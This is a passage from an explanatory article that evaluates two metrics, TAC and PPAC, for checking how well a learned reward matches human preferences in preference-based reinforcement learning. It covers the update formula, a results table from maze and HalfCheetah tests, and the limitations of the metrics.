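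5. For each starting state, it compares the resulting ranking with the order in which it created the policies, then averages the results.

Each improvement in step 3 makes actions with a high estimated value more likely:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s) \, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

$\bar Q(s)$ is the average value of the current policy's actions in that state, and α controls the step size. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, α is 1, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time. It chooses the better action 73% of the time after one update, 88% after two and 95% after three. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, every update improves the policy under the true reward.

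The comparison in step 5 uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a policy's positions in the two rankings,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

If a reward ranks five policies correctly except for swapping the best two, its ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. PPAC ranges from −1 to 1, as TAC does.

Wang and colleagues tested five reward functions in ten versions of a maze with a locked door, and on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. They designed the rewards to decrease in quality down the table, except that the true reward and its shaped version should score the same.

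| Reward function | TAC, maze | PPAC, maze | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards with added bonuses from the true one, while TAC gives them all a perfect score. This result was likely because every pair contained one trajectory from a fully trained agent and one from a half-trained agent, which even a flawed reward can distinguish. Twelve varied trajectories, as in the study by Muslimani and colleagues, would have tested TAC harder.

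The ranking of the rewards by quality is also an assumption. Adding a small bonus for another goal might leave the best policy unchanged, in which case an agent trained on the modified reward would be as good as one trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues report no scores for agents trained on the five rewards, so the table can't show whether a PPAC of 0.64 predicts worse behaviour than one of 0.98.

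The strongly negative scores in the last row are also misleading. A score near −1 means that a reward ranks the policies backwards, but an uninformative reward should rank them in no consistent order. In the maze, episode length probably explains the score, because a constant positive reward favours slow agents. A constant negative reward would favour the fastest agents and could score close to 1, even though it is just as uninformative about anything except time.

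Ordinary PbRL data fit these assumptions badly. The clips in a query usually come from the same agent as it improves, and a clip preferred in one comparison may be rejected in the next. The preferred clips are therefore neither optimal nor produced by a single policy. Wang and colleagues' test data met the assumptions because they took the preferred and rejected trajectories from two chosen agents.

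They acknowledge that the guarantee of steady improvement fails if the estimate of Q is poor, which is likely with few comparisons. More data would not fully solve the problem, because two possible true rewards can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. An expert would behave identically under both, so PPAC would construct the same series of policies. If that series includes policies that the two rewards rank differently, its order is wrong for one of them.

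PPAC also needs an environment to run the policies in. With 20 policies, 50 starting states and ten runs from each state, step 4 takes 10,000 episodes. That is practical in a simulator but rarely on a robot. TAC needs no new episodes because the program only scores existing trajectories.

Wang and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good reward, because the score covers only the behaviour in the supplied trajectories. Both coefficients also treat the person's comparisons as correct. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their metric could mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. If a camera angle fooled the annotator, a reward with the same error would score higher than one without it.
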